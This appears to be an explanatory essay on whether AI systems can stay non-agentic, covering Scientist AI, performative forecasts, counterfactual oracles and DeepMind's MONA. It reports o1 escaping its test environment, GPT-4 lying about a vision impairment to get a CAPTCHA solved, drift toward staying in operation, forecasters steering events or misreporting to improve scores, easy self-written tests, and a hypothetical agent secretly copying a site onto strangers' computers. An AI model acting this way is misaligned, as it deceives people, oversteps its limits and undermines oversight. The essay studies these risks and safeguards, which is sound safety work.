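The economic part of the argument is mostly about speed. Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, five for the AI's calculation and five for a person's approval. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the decision still takes just over five minutes, nearly all of it for the person's approval. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, people at first improved on the programs' play. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

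Branwen also argues that a system that chooses its own data can learn much more from each observation. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material cracks. If it has to fix all its tests in advance, it needs about 1,000 to find the answer to the nearest degree. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can start at 500 degrees and halve the range each time, which takes ten tests. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained.

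These examples support a limited kind of agency. AlphaGo's practice games affected nothing outside the computer, and a program that picks the next test temperature cannot take unrelated actions such as sending an email. Developers can let a system choose its data and computations during training, then use the finished system only to answer questions. This is harder in a field like medicine, where nobody can simulate the results accurately and learning requires real experiments. People could run the experiments that Scientist AI recommended and add the results to its next round of training, but it would learn more slowly than an agent running a laboratory.

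Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that language models see most of their data while learning to imitate a fixed body of text. This stage doesn't require them to act, but developers then use trial and error to teach them to reason. A system that skipped the second stage might know as much as other systems but solve fewer problems, unless the Explainer provided another way to reason.

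The economic argument is about what companies will choose to build, not what is possible. Branwen reads Drexler as predicting that narrow tools will win commercially despite the advantages of agency. Companies' enthusiasm for agents since then supports Branwen's opposing view. However, he accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, so the outcome depends partly on how much governments and customers are willing to give up for caution.

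### Whether training for hard tasks produces drive

Yudkowsky and Soares think that agency would emerge even if developers did not want it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven, because long, hard tasks require initiative. They cite OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. In another case, GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

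Bengio explains that training could have this effect because trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward, so the finished model acts as if the rewards were still coming. A model that is good at finding ways to succeed may therefore adopt instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, even if no one rewarded those goals directly.

Bengio and the book agree about much of the danger in current training but differ over whether developers can avoid it. If drive comes from rewarding outcomes, training on fixed data should prevent it. If drive comes from solving hard problems, Scientist AI would acquire it as soon as the system became good enough to be useful. Drexler holds instead that models learn goal-directed behaviour as a skill for particular tasks, and that this skill need not turn into a lasting goal of their own.

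The cases of o1 and GPT-4 do not settle whether a highly capable system can stay non-agentic, because both models had been trained with reinforcement learning and were trying to complete a task. A better test would be to train one model on outcomes and another on fixed data until both could solve equally hard problems, then compare how they behave when they meet an obstacle.

Training a system on fixed data may not be enough to keep it non-agentic. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate an agent. Scientist AI's relabelled data is meant to prevent such imitation. A subtler possibility is that a network develops an internal process that pursues a goal while the network's answers look honest. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to coordinate many errors, so their theorem covers it. They admit that some of the network's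 internal reasoning might never appear in the Explainer's statements.

### Building an agent from a predictor

Even if developers build a predictor without goals, a user can supply a goal, such as keeping a website online for a year, by connecting the predictor to something like Tallinn's master program. That program would repeatedly carry out whichever action the predictor rated most likely to succeed.

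| Action | Chance the website stays online | Chance of serious harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90% | 0% |
| Rent a backup server | 97% | 0% |
| Secretly copy the site onto strangers' computers | 99% | 60% |

The program would choose the secret copying, even though the predictor has no preference about the website and answered every question honestly. The loop also reintroduces the usual reasons to seek resources and resist interference.

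An agent built this way is still easier to inspect than one whose goals come from training, because its goal is a line of code and anyone could learn of the harm by asking an honest predictor. If the program rejected every action with more than a 1 percent chance of serious harm, it would rent the server. LawZero intends to build agents like this, in which the Predictor checks actions that another model proposes. But a careless or malicious user could leave out the check, and nothing inside the predictor would stop them.

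*LLMs as a planning overhang* concludes from this that if people are going to build agents anyway, it might be safer to do so early, while planners are still weak. If excellent non-agentic planners already existed, the first serious agents would be much more capable as soon as they arrived. That would be a poor reason to hurry if developers can keep the best planners secure, or if research on non-agentic systems also produces better safeguards.

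### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecaster can change the world even if no one runs it in a loop that lets it act as an agent. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether there will be a bank run, in which depositors all rush to withdraw their money. If the published forecast is that a run is likely, people panic and the chance of a run is 95 percent; otherwise it is 5 percent. Forecasts of 95 percent and 5 percent would both be accurate, so the AI can't use honesty to choose between them, yet the choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

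*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses a smoother version of this example. A prediction is performative if making it affects the outcome. In this version, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all accurate, and the paper calls such forecasts fixed points.

Rewarding accuracy can make matters worse. Forecasts are often scored by their squared error. If the forecast is an accurate probability *p*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain. Suppose depositors react only to whether the forecast is above or below 50 percent.

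| Chance of a run after a high forecast | Chance after a low forecast | Expected error, high | Expected error, low | Forecast with the better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | Neither |
| 80% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.0475 | Low, which helps the bank |
| 99% | 20% | 0.0099 | 0.16 | High, which ruins the bank |

In the last row, a forecaster that cared only about its score would cause the run because panic is easier to predict than calm.

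The AI might also score better by being inaccurate. Suppose instead that the chance of a run is 30 percent plus half the forecast. The only accurate forecast is 60 percent, with an expected error of 0.24. If the AI exaggerates and says 100 percent, the true chance rises to 80 percent, but the expected error falls to 0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty in ordinary forecasting. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

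A forecaster would behave like this only if something favoured forecasts for their effects. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways this could happen by accident. A model might learn to compare possible forecasts and pick the one it expects to score best. A model trained only on historical data, which its forecasts could not affect, might behave differently when its forecasts can affect outcomes. Selection might also happen outside training. For example, a bank that tries 50 forecasting models and keeps the one with the best record last year may end up with one that steers its customers.

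### Keeping forecasts from steering events

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed one remedy in 2017, the counterfactual oracle. Software hides a small share of the AI's answers at random, say one in 100, so that nobody reads them. It later trains the AI only on how well the hidden answers matched what happened. A hidden answer cannot influence anyone, and the AI has no information about which answers the software will hide. The AI therefore scores best by always predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the newspaper example, where depositors stay calm unless they hear a warning, it would forecast 5 percent.

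This works well for warnings. If the oracle predicts that a dam would fail if nobody read the prediction, engineers who read it know to repair the dam. But the oracle cannot predict how people will react when a central bank announces the forecast, because it predicts only what would happen if nobody read the forecast. It also learns from only one answer in 100, and only when people can observe the outcome.

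Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response, but this gives the forecaster a new way to manipulate them. Suppose treatment A cures 50 percent of patients and treatment B cures 25 percent. A forecaster that optimizes for its accuracy score can claim that A cures only 20 percent. The hospital then chooses B, whose results are easier to predict, and never tries A, so it never discovers that the forecast was false.

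Hudson would use two forecasters and score each by how much more accurate it is than the other. Steering the hospital towards B would make both forecasters' jobs easier by the same amount, so neither would gain. He proves that, if both forecasters know the true probabilities, a hospital with a suitable decision rule will choose the better treatment. In small experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulative behaviour models had already learned. The method requires a second forecaster, and does not always reward complete honesty about the treatment the hospital rejects.

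Scientist AI handles the problem in the code around the Predictor. The Predictor treats publishing a forecast as an action and estimates its effects. If several forecasts would prove accurate, the code picks one by a written rule, such as choosing the forecast with the least predicted harm. The code would publish the 5 percent forecast, which would probably save the bank. The system still influences the outcome, but people can read and change the rule.

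Sometimes no forecast would be accurate. If drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a jam, and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts a clear road, both predictions will be wrong. The code would then output the forecast with the smallest error. Branwen notes that people in Los Angeles already blame route planners for making traffic worse, so even a tool as simple as Karnofsky's original model can affect the traffic it predicts.

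### Limiting agency by degree

Developers can build systems that fall between an unrestricted agent and a system that only answers questions. They can limit how far ahead an agent is trained to look, what it can do, or how long it runs before someone checks its work.

Google DeepMind's MONA, published in 2025, limits how far ahead the training looks. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. A strange plan can therefore become stronger even if nobody understands it, as long as it pays off in the end. MONA changes the credit for each step:

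ordinary training: reward now + rewards from later steps

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval of this step

Under MONA, the overseer considers the future when deciding whether to approve an action, but the agent gets no credit for what happens later. In one of DeepMind's experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training encouraged it to write easy tests that a faulty program could pass. With MONA, its reward for writing the tests did not depend on whether the program later passed them.

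An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good long-term strategy if its overseer fails to see the strategy's value. A Go program trained this way by a human expert might never learn the winning moves that experts consider mistakes. MONA also affects only what the agent learns, so people can still let the finished agent run for hours.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever it has learned. An email assistant that can write drafts but not send them cannot send an embarrassing email while its user is asleep, but it also cannot answer an urgent one. The more people need an agent to act in their absence, the more such a limit reduces its usefulness.

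Drexler's bounded tasks limit how long each system works. Splitting up a job this way reduces errors only if the work is checked between tasks and faulty pieces are redone, because ten tasks of ten steps contain as many chances for error as one task of 100 steps. Each check takes time, and each system's findings have to be passed to the next.

People can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts. They seem to take this more seriously than approving single commands, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often. But an agent that must follow a fixed plan can't adapt, just as a driver who must follow the printed list of turns to the airport is stuck at the first closed road. The passenger could instead approve any route that takes less than 40 minutes and avoids toll roads. The driver could then get around the closure, but the passenger wouldn't know the route in advance and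 would have to think of every other important restriction before setting off.
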